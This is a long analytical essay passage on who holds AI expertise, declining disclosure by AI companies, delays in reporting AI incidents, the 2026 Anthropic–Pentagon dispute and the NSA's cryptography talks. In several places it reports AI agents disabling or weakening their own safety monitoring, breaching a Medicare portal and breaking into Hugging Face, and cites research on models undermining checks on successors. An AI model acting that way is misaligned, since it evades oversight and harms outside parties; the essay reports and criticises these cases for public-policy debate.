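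These figures are a poor guide to where the experts are. OpenAI had almost three times as many notable models in 2025 as Anthropic, which had seven, but that doesn't mean it had almost three times as many experts. A company that releases a model in three versions may add three to the count, while one that spends the year on a single large model adds one. A model used only internally and never mentioned adds nothing. Universities also took part more often than the single model suggests, since Tsinghua University in Beijing worked on four and the University of Illinois on three.

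Epoch AI also keeps a wider list that includes smaller and less prominent models. By the end of 2025 it held 1,618 American models, 849 Chinese ones and about 1,200 from the rest of the world, according to Stanford HAI. About a third of the models came from outside the two leading countries. Those two countries were far more dominant among the notable models of 2025, with American organisations involved in 50 and Chinese ones in 30. Although many people around the world know how to build an AI model, few outside a handful of companies have recently built one at the frontier.

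### Where the researchers work

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, described a long-term shift of AI researchers into industry. About 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Companies were also hiring AI professors at about eight times the 2006 rate.

The movement has since slowed, at least among new graduates in the United States and Canada. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web summary of the same annual report, says that the number of new AI doctorates rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, that all the growth went to academia, and that industry's share stayed flat. The full chapter's figures differ a little from this. Stanford HAI counts 280 new doctorates entering industry in 2022 and 288 in 2024, so the number stayed nearly flat while the share fell from 77% to 65%. Academia went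 from 79 to 145 and took 66 of the 80 extra graduates. (One chart puts industry's share at 62.75%, because it also counts graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation.)

This is modestly good news for anyone who wants more independent experts. Companies still hired twice as many of the 2024 graduates as universities did, and an academic job may be a temporary research post that the researcher then leaves for a company. The survey also covers only new graduates, so it misses the hiring of famous professors, which removes far more expertise from public life than hiring students does.

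Nine of the new AI doctorate holders in the survey went into government in 2024, up from three in 2022. This is the smallest number in the survey, but it may matter most for military AI. Government also hires experienced people, and plenty of officials without AI doctorates can test software well, but nine is very few for all the agencies in two countries that need to check suppliers' claims.

**Judging a model without being able to build one.** Academics can't train anything close to a frontier model. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. University budgets have not grown that fast, so the gap is widening.

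Even so, people can do a lot of useful checking without much computing power. They can put thousands of questions to a public model and record its mistakes, or look for errors in a company's own tests. For example, if a test's questions were also in the model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which would inflate its score. Spotting this problem takes statistical training and access to the data.

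Outsiders can estimate how much computing a company used to train a model. When the company reveals what hardware it used and for how long, Epoch AI can work out the total from the speed of the chips. It can also calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. If the company publishes none of this, Epoch AI may compare the model's test results with those of models whose computing use it knows. This last method is rough, but like the St Louis tooth survey, it produces a figure that those with the best data have chosen not to publish.

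Small laboratories can sometimes build competitive models too. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it achieved comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits the institute's careful choice of training data. Building such a model also teaches researchers things they cannot learn by questioning another developer's chatbot.

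Academics can't repeat a frontier training run, so they have to trust companies' explanations of why a model turned out as it did. They also can't test a model they can't access. For most military questions, lack of access is the bigger obstacle. To explain a targeting system's false alarms to a legislature, a statistician needs the test results and some footage from the district where the system is used, rather than more computing power.

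### Who speaks to Congress

American legislators hear from AI companies much more than they used to. Stanford HAI counted five witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025, and reports that industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. The 13% covers the whole 115th Congress, which sat in 2017 and 2018, rather than just the five witnesses in 2017. The smallest number of witnesses that fits the percentages for all four groups in that Congress is 23, including three from industry.

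| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | Probable number | 2025 | Probable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 3 | 37% | 38 |
| Universities | 26% | 6 | 15% | 15 |
| Government | 35% | 8 | 10% | 10 |
| Other, including nonprofits | 26% | 6 | 38% | 39 |

The first set of percentages is based on so few people that a few more invitations would have changed it a lot. The share from universities has also fluctuated, reaching 35% in 2019–20 before it fell. Congress held so many more hearings that the number of academics probably more than doubled even as their share shrank. The share of government officials fell the most.

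Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, but nonprofits and others were slightly ahead of it in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the witnesses came from outside industry, which is evidence against the idea that legislators hear mainly from insiders. But legislators also get advice outside public hearings, and companies can afford many more private meetings than a university department can. Hearings on national security and defence had 74 witnesses in nine years, or about eight a year, which is few for a technology with hundreds of reported uses in the Pentagon.

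### What companies publish

Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, the software that turns data into a model, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020 they published training code about as often as they withheld it. Independent experts need this code to repeat a company's work and check whether its explanation of a model's behaviour is right. Voters can debate military AI without it, just as they could debate nuclear weapons without Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb.

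Companies have also become more guarded about publishing research. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind, long known for publishing freely, was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategic. Six months was a trivial delay in the nuclear programme, but an AI company may replace its best model in that time.

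Such limits may explain part of a change in the most-cited AI papers. Stanford HAI found that companies working alone wrote 19 of the top 100 papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Academics wrote the most in both years. The drop somewhat overstates the decline in companies' contributions, because the count excludes papers they wrote with universities, and Google's researchers contributed to seven of the top papers of 2024. Citation counts also cannot show whether a company has stopped publishing its best ideas or has had fewer good ones.

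### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough audit of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions covered what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing. Thirty covered the model itself and its risks, and 36 covered how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

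The team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on themselves. The team then chose six more that had not written reports, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and used an AI agent to help search for their public statements. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or publish more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

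The average score was 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. AI companies probably became less transparent between 2024 and 2025, but by much less than 18 points. Many accounts present the drop as a collapse in openness, including one from Stanford HAI, which says that AI companies "grew less transparent".

Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several of the others stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point by saying that its model could do "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the results.

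The set of companies scored had also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, giving them 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

Comparing the same companies in both years is fairer, though the new questions still affect the result. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell:

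| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Stricter questions could easily explain a loss of two to six points. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which lost half its score while still taking part. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so it lost points for information it might have been willing to disclose. The public still loses that information, but failing to write a report is different from withdrawing information.

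Some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer with one of the highest scores, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Fewer companies than before described the stages of training, and only half as many agreed to write reports. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

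A high score wouldn't necessarily help anyone debate military AI, because only one of the 100 questions asks about a model's largest government contracts. A company could answer every other question perfectly and still keep its work for a defence ministry secret. The contracts question is one of seven about who uses the model and for what, on which the companies averaged 29%. Google and Anthropic each earned two of the seven points, and OpenAI earned one. Amazon and xAI earned none, so neither had adequately disclosed its government contracts for the model in question.

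A low score can also hide useful disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI published almost nothing about their training data and computing, but they were among only four companies that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. They were also among only three that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Much of this appears in system cards, long documents that describe a model's tests and known problems. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use will learn more from those results than from the size of its training set.

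Outsiders, including legislators, usually have to take the results on trust, much as they would if they were told a targeting system's error rate but couldn't see the footage. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

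### Do companies have to be so secretive?

IBM scored 95 and earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how much it cares about disclosure, since nothing in the industry prevents a very high score. This slightly overstates the case, because a company that has spent a hundred times as much as IBM has better reasons to keep its methods from rivals. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is small by frontier standards, and hardly anyone would try very hard to copy it.

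But competition doesn't justify every secret. Companies often withhold details of training data because authors and publishers are suing them over it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Publishing risk tests could likewise encourage lawsuits from people a model has harmed. These are understandable reasons for a company to keep quiet, but they also give the public reason to want the information.

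Security is the most respectable argument for secrecy, and the audit provides a small test of it. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, adequately described how they protect their model weights from theft. Google and Anthropic had both cited security when they declined to answer other questions. Evidently, a general description of these protections doesn't help thieves very much, which fits the idea of second-order publicity.

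Some information counts as missing only because it is hard to find. For the six companies that hadn't written reports, the AI agent found relevant statements that the human researchers had overlooked, on an average of 13 questions per company. It also missed things the humans had found on an average of eight, and an expert had to remove irrelevant material from its results. Agents like this could make audits much cheaper and let the few available experts do more of them. But the team built its agent on Anthropic's Claude, so it was auditing Anthropic partly with Anthropic's own product. Nothing suggests that this distorted the scores, but relying on frontier models to examine frontier companies makes outside experts slightly less independent.

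### What happens before release

All these counts are based on models that developers have released or announced. Wan and colleagues scored each company on one public flagship model and left out any developer that had released nothing in 2025. A company that kept its best model for its own staff would be scored on a weaker one.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety laboratory Apollo Research in 2025, Stix and colleagues expected this to become a serious problem. They reasoned that companies would first use their most capable models to speed up their own AI research. Each improved model could then help to build the next, and the company might get far ahead of what the public had seen, with no change visible from the outside.

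Like Kokotajlo, they worried about models with unintended goals and about the power of a few insiders. They thought such a model might help design its successors and weaken the checks on them. They proposed that companies reduce both dangers by applying their safety policies to internal use, limiting which employees and systems can use a new model, and sharing some information with governments.

Their paper is mainly an argument about the future, based partly on how other dangerous industries handle products before sale. We can't judge from it how likely either danger is, but part of the problem has already appeared. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. No customer or journalist could have noticed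 this, and the public knows about it because OpenAI decided to publish it.

Before a release, outsiders often don't know that a model exists. Even if they do, they can't see how much of the company's research it does, which internal systems it can change, or how often it has caused trouble. A company could publish general answers to these questions without revealing anything about how to build the model. Some already disclose related information, though not what their unreleased models have been doing. Seven of the 13 companies in the audit described the stages of a release, and Google said that a release may begin with internal testing. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek disclosed how they divide computing power among their teams.

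### How long outsiders wait

OpenAI's incidents of 2026 show roughly how long it can take the public to learn of an event inside a company. By October 16 the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The delay varied because OpenAI published the cases in batches. Any June case in the October batch would have been published at least 15 weeks after it happened.

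In one of the June incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was between nine and 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates, and some of it may be time that OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done. Either way, Australians spent the winter debating AI without knowing that an agent had broken into a government system.

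Incidents became public sooner when they harmed people whom the responsible organisation did not control, because those people could speak for themselves. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The evaluation group METR published an investigation in August. Similarly, in 1954 the contaminated crew of the Lucky Dragon made an American secret public within two weeks.

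A few months is far shorter than the decades that nuclear documents stayed secret, but longer than the 30 days of early access in the president's order. A company could therefore have an incident with one model and release a new one before anyone outside the company knew what had gone wrong.

Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 a year earlier. The rise could come from more accidents, wider use of AI, or more journalists looking for incidents. The database's editors work largely from press reports, and incidents that stay inside a company don't appear. Its coverage also leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, Stanford HAI warns.

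OpenAI's reports therefore deserve some credit, because they embarrassed the company and described several cases that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases it left out, so the 19 it published could be nearly all of them or a small selection. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

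### Open weights

Open weights are the best evidence that frontier AI is less closed than the nuclear programme was. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through a company's servers. By late 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed ones. Citizens in 1950 could not examine a bomb of comparably recent design.

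Anyone with enough computing power can test an open model for as long as they like, without asking permission or telling the developer what they are looking for. They can study its internal workings and train it further to see whether its safeguards hold. The developer can't withdraw access from anyone who already has a copy, whether they are a critic or a criminal.

The weights alone don't show how a developer made the model. In the Transparency Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the three more influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for all companies. Stanford HAI also cites an openness index in which the firm Artificial Analysis gave points for disclosing the data used in the first stage of training. Only two of the models shown, K2 Think and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any of these points.

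Open models help most with general questions about what AI can do. If a researcher finds that an open model often misidentifies vehicles in poor light, a legislator has good reason to ask whether the closed system in a ministry's proposal does the same. The supplier may answer that its model is newer and was trained on military footage. Both claims could be true, but the researcher could not check either using the open model.

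## Case reports: the Pentagon contract dispute and the NSA's cryptography request

Audits revealed little about AI companies' government contracts, but parts of some contracts became public in 2026 because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and appealed to the public. Later that year, reporters uncovered talks between AI companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The talks had been kept private for months.

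### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where military users used Claude through the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. But it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on a later court opinion.

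In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this wording covers refusals built into the software as well as restrictions in a contract.

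US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the same month, and the press later reported that the forces had used Claude in the operation. By February 20 the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from military contracts. A senior official told Axios that the department would "make sure they pay a price" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*).

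On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth announced the designation on social media, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The formal finding followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Meanwhile the military was reportedly still using Claude in the war with Iran. According to the Washington Post, Claude was proposing targets.

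Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon, which had taken a few days to negotiate. The agreement allowed any lawful use but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. By March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new wording that banned intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The company also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

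General Groves could keep Szilard's petition from the president in 1945, but the employees in 2026 could publish their letter, and OpenAI changed its agreement within days.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. It contested one designation, along with the president's ban, in federal court in San Francisco. The other designation fell under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

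In February Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had doubted that either law applied. Congress wrote them with foreign adversaries in mind, and they concern hostile acts such as sabotage and subversion, which are very different from a company openly telling its customer what it won't allow. The government had previously issued only one order under the 2018 law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

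In late August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation before her. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found it "illegal and baseless". She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the president's ban and an order from Hegseth barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

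On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that a supplier's restrictions could endanger an operation even if the supplier meant no harm. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

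Both rulings can stand because they concern separate government decisions under separate laws, and the D.C. Circuit doesn't hear appeals from California. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors build for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and an aircraft manufacturer with an Air Force contract can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for its opinions, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought he had a reasonable security concern.

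On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse pointed out in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and expected it to take this case too. A win would come late for Anthropic, because the 180 days for removing its products had run out in early September, before the panel ruled.

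### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon could claim to be defending democracy, because voters choose the president, who chooses the defence secretary, while nobody elected Amodei. Rozenshtein compares Anthropic's position to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then deciding which missions it could fly. He also asks readers who distrust Trump to imagine a different president in 2029, whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Few of those readers would want the supplier to have that veto.

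But this argument holds only if voters can find out what their officials do. Voters can't remove a defence secretary for a use of Claude they have never heard of. In Dahl's terms, people delegate power safely only if they know enough to set conditions on it. Under "any lawful use", those conditions come from laws that Congress mostly wrote before the technology existed.

The other side based its democratic argument on that gap in the law. Suppose the law lets an intelligence officer read anything people post in public. Legislators had little reason to worry about this when no agency could afford enough officers to read everybody's posts. Software can read them all and compile a file on each person, and the law may still permit this though no legislature debated it. A supplier that refuses to help gives the public some time to decide whether it wants such surveillance. Anthropic also argued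 against autonomous weapons on the technical ground that AI isn't yet reliable enough to operate them safely.

The time gained may be short, because the Pentagon can buy from a rival, as it did within hours. Anthropic's limits are also one company's opinion on questions about which reasonable people disagree. Rozenshtein suggests that agencies may need automated analysis of public information to find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce civilian deaths.

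Rozenshtein thinks the basic conflict is easy to resolve: a company may refuse to sell on the government's terms, and the government may then buy from someone else. Punishing the company goes further, because the threatened designation would have forced other businesses to stop doing business with it too. Eight of the ten largest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products.

His main complaint is that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling these questions between themselves. He wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military may buy, on what conditions, and what suppliers must or must not build into them, and to require reports on how the military uses AI. A law would still apply after a change of supplier or president. Members of Congress introduced bills after the dispute.

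Congress could do some of this without seeing many secrets. In 1946 it decided, without publishing a bomb design, whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. It could also decide whether a machine may choose a human target without a person's approval. Testing Anthropic's claim about reliability would be harder, because legislators would need error rates from realistic trials and someone independent to interpret them.

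### Military policy made by contract

Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University's law school, calls the current system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its signatories, who can negotiate it in private, keep the text to themselves and amend it over a weekend. Laws apply more widely, and Congress normally debates them in public.

If a company believes the military is using its model in a way the contract forbids, its options depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, it must usually keep supplying the model during the dispute, and if it wins, it will probably receive money. By then the military may have been using the model as it liked for months or years.

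Many of the AI deals, however, seem to be "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main rulebook for federal purchases. A company with such an agreement has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. If its model reaches the military inside another firm's product, as Claude did through Palantir, some of the relevant terms may be in a commercial agreement between the two firms. OpenAI didn't say which kind of deal it had signed, so outsiders couldn't tell how it might enforce the limits it had announced.

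A company with a strong enough contract could withdraw its model, but that wouldn't undo the use it objected to, and the government might not allow the withdrawal. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

Tillipman also found weaknesses in OpenAI's amendment, which bans intentional surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asks the system to map a foreign smuggling ring and it returns a list of an American's phone contacts, that might not count as intentional under the published wording. The ban also applies "consistent with applicable laws", and in practice the Pentagon decides what those laws allow. Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

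The best protection in OpenAI's deal may be technical. The company says it runs the model only in the cloud, controls the software that checks requests, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It could therefore block a forbidden use. But Hegseth wanted models without such constraints, and outsiders do not know which part of the agreement would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use. Altman told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

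A contract with some limits is better than one without any, and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government whatever it signs. Contracts can also keep up with AI models in a way that legislation can't. These are good reasons to have contracts, but they don't explain why the public can't read the terms that concern the surveillance of Americans, at least with the operational details removed.

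### What the dispute made public

Outsiders learned a good deal about the quarrel, but the kind of fact varied with its source.

| How it became public | What people learned |
|---|---|
| Press reports from unnamed sources | Claude's reported use in the Maduro raid and in proposing targets in Iran |
| Company statements | Anthropic's two prohibitions; part of OpenAI's agreement and its amendment |
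| Court records | The dates of the ultimatum and the formal finding, and the Pentagon's reasons for it |
| Official announcements | The "any lawful use" policy, the designation and the president's ban |

The government announced its policies and decisions, but what the public knew about operations came from reporters. The lawsuits added a reliable chronology and an official explanation that a judge had examined. The full agreements stayed secret, and the public did not learn what Claude had done in Venezuela, how commanders checked the targets it proposed, or how often it made mistakes or refused a request.

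On balance, the dispute did more to open up debate than closed development did to restrict it. Hegseth's policy could have entered dozens of contracts with little notice if every supplier had accepted it. Because one refused, many more people heard that the Pentagon wanted to remove suppliers' restrictions, and some of them got OpenAI to change its terms. Pollsters also began asking Americans which side they supported. The scientists whom Truman silenced over the hydrogen bomb could not bring their disagreement to the public in this way.

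The debate was mostly about who should decide, but the two sides also disagreed about facts that few outsiders could check. Anthropic said that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said that restrictions could make a model fail in the middle of an operation. Records of how often Claude had wrongly refused military requests would help test his claim. If it had refused one lawful request in ten, many of Anthropic's supporters might have changed their minds. At one in 100,000, the failure that concerned the judges would have seemed unlikely. Only the government and its suppliers are likely to have such figures. This case meets the test for showing that secrecy limited a debate about as well as any from 2026, although we can't be sure that publishing the figures would have changed the argument.

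The debate also needed an unusual company to start it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its request for a rehearing warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other suppliers may decide to sign quietly, much as scientists who followed the Oppenheimer hearing may have kept their advice to themselves. But Anthropic's refusal also won it customers, and a company that sells mainly to the public might think the publicity worth the lost contract.

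### The NSA's request

Outsiders heard much less when AI companies and the government agreed to keep something quiet. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described AI-assisted research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Those results affected no system in use. The companies took later, more serious findings to the government instead of publishing them.

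VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, that their work on the relevant mathematics was advancing much faster than expected. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research.

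On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused its cryptography research. On December 2, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, the New York Times reported that, according to its sources, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

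The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", but on the same day it and two other agencies issued a joint statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

Some outsiders had been told more but couldn't share it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that he couldn't yet give all the details (collected with other reactions in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In 1968 Edward Stern, the Seattle physicist with a security clearance, could tell his colleagues that their public arguments about missile defence were correct. Prince had no public argument to confirm, so he could only urge people to act.

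On December 5 the two companies confirmed in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards. They also said they had reported the findings promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name any affected system, describe their methods, give exact dates or mention a pause. The White House promoted the statement, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the companies and the administration working together to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled the markets.

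Public accounts still differ on what happened, so someone arguing for or against the pause couldn't be certain that there had been one. According to two Reuters sources, Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Reuters report, which said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause request and denied that it was slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

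### Was the secrecy justified?

It almost certainly was for the findings themselves. Banks, hospitals and armies need time to replace their encryption, and anyone who learned how to exploit a weakness could do so before they finished. The two companies expected to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations have fewer experts.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, supported careful disclosure and closer coordination with the security agencies but opposed slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She also doubted that a few laboratories or a single country could keep a mathematical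 discovery to themselves.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. But her job doesn't depend on the NSA or the AI companies, which makes her a fairly independent expert on this question. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to like her conclusion, cited her in their joint statement. She reached that conclusion from public information about the discoveries, so she couldn't have considered any evidence the NSA might have had that a particular line of work was unusually dangerous.

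Her argument about rivals is strong but incomplete. Even a six-month pause would give defenders more time to convert their systems. It would help much less if Chinese laboratories were close behind, and outsiders can't judge how close they are. Franck and his colleagues disagreed with their government about much the same question in 1945.

It is harder to say whether the government should have admitted earlier that it was asking for a pause. Second-order publicity would require it to, but a rival who learns that the NSA wants a certain kind of research stopped also learns that the research is worth doing. Sagar's objection that explaining a secret can give it away applies well here.

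Officials could have announced in the spring that companies must tell the government about serious weaknesses in encryption, and that the NSA might ask them to hold back related work. Announcing these general rules would not have revealed that a weakness existed. Citizens could then have asked whether the NSA is the right agency for this role, since it protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, and might prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. The US government has already published its procedure for deciding whether to reveal the software flaws it discovers or keep them for its own use, so it can evidently discuss such matters in public.

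VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the officials have handled the encryption problem well, and they may have, since no other federal agency has the staff to test the best models for such dangers. But the president's June order made early government access voluntary. If VandeHei's sources are right, Americans have been debating a voluntary system while their government operated a stricter one. That would be a deep secret, which voters can't be said to have authorised. His account doesn't identify the models or the sources, so it is weaker evidence than the court records in the Anthropic case.

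### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on strong encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, took the unusual step of arguing publicly that some of this work could harm national security. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and others, including the NSA's general counsel.

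In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse and publish anyway. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, wrote a dissent. The government had placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978 and withdrawn it after protests. Some researchers sent in their papers, others ignored the system, and open cryptography kept growing. By 2026 it had produced the public standards that the NSA wanted everyone to switch to.

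The 1981 system comes close to what Thompson meant by second-order publicity. The NSA could keep secret its reasons for objecting to a particular paper, but anyone could read the rules and Davida's argument against them. In 2026 the companies and officials agreed on what to withhold but published no rules.

The reported request also went further than the 1981 system, which covered papers that researchers had already written. The NSA reportedly asked the AI companies to stop the research itself. The companies' response also mattered more. Hundreds of academics worked on cryptography in the early 1980s, so one professor withholding a paper made little difference. Only a handful of companies have the models that made these discoveries, and much of the work would stop if they all agreed.

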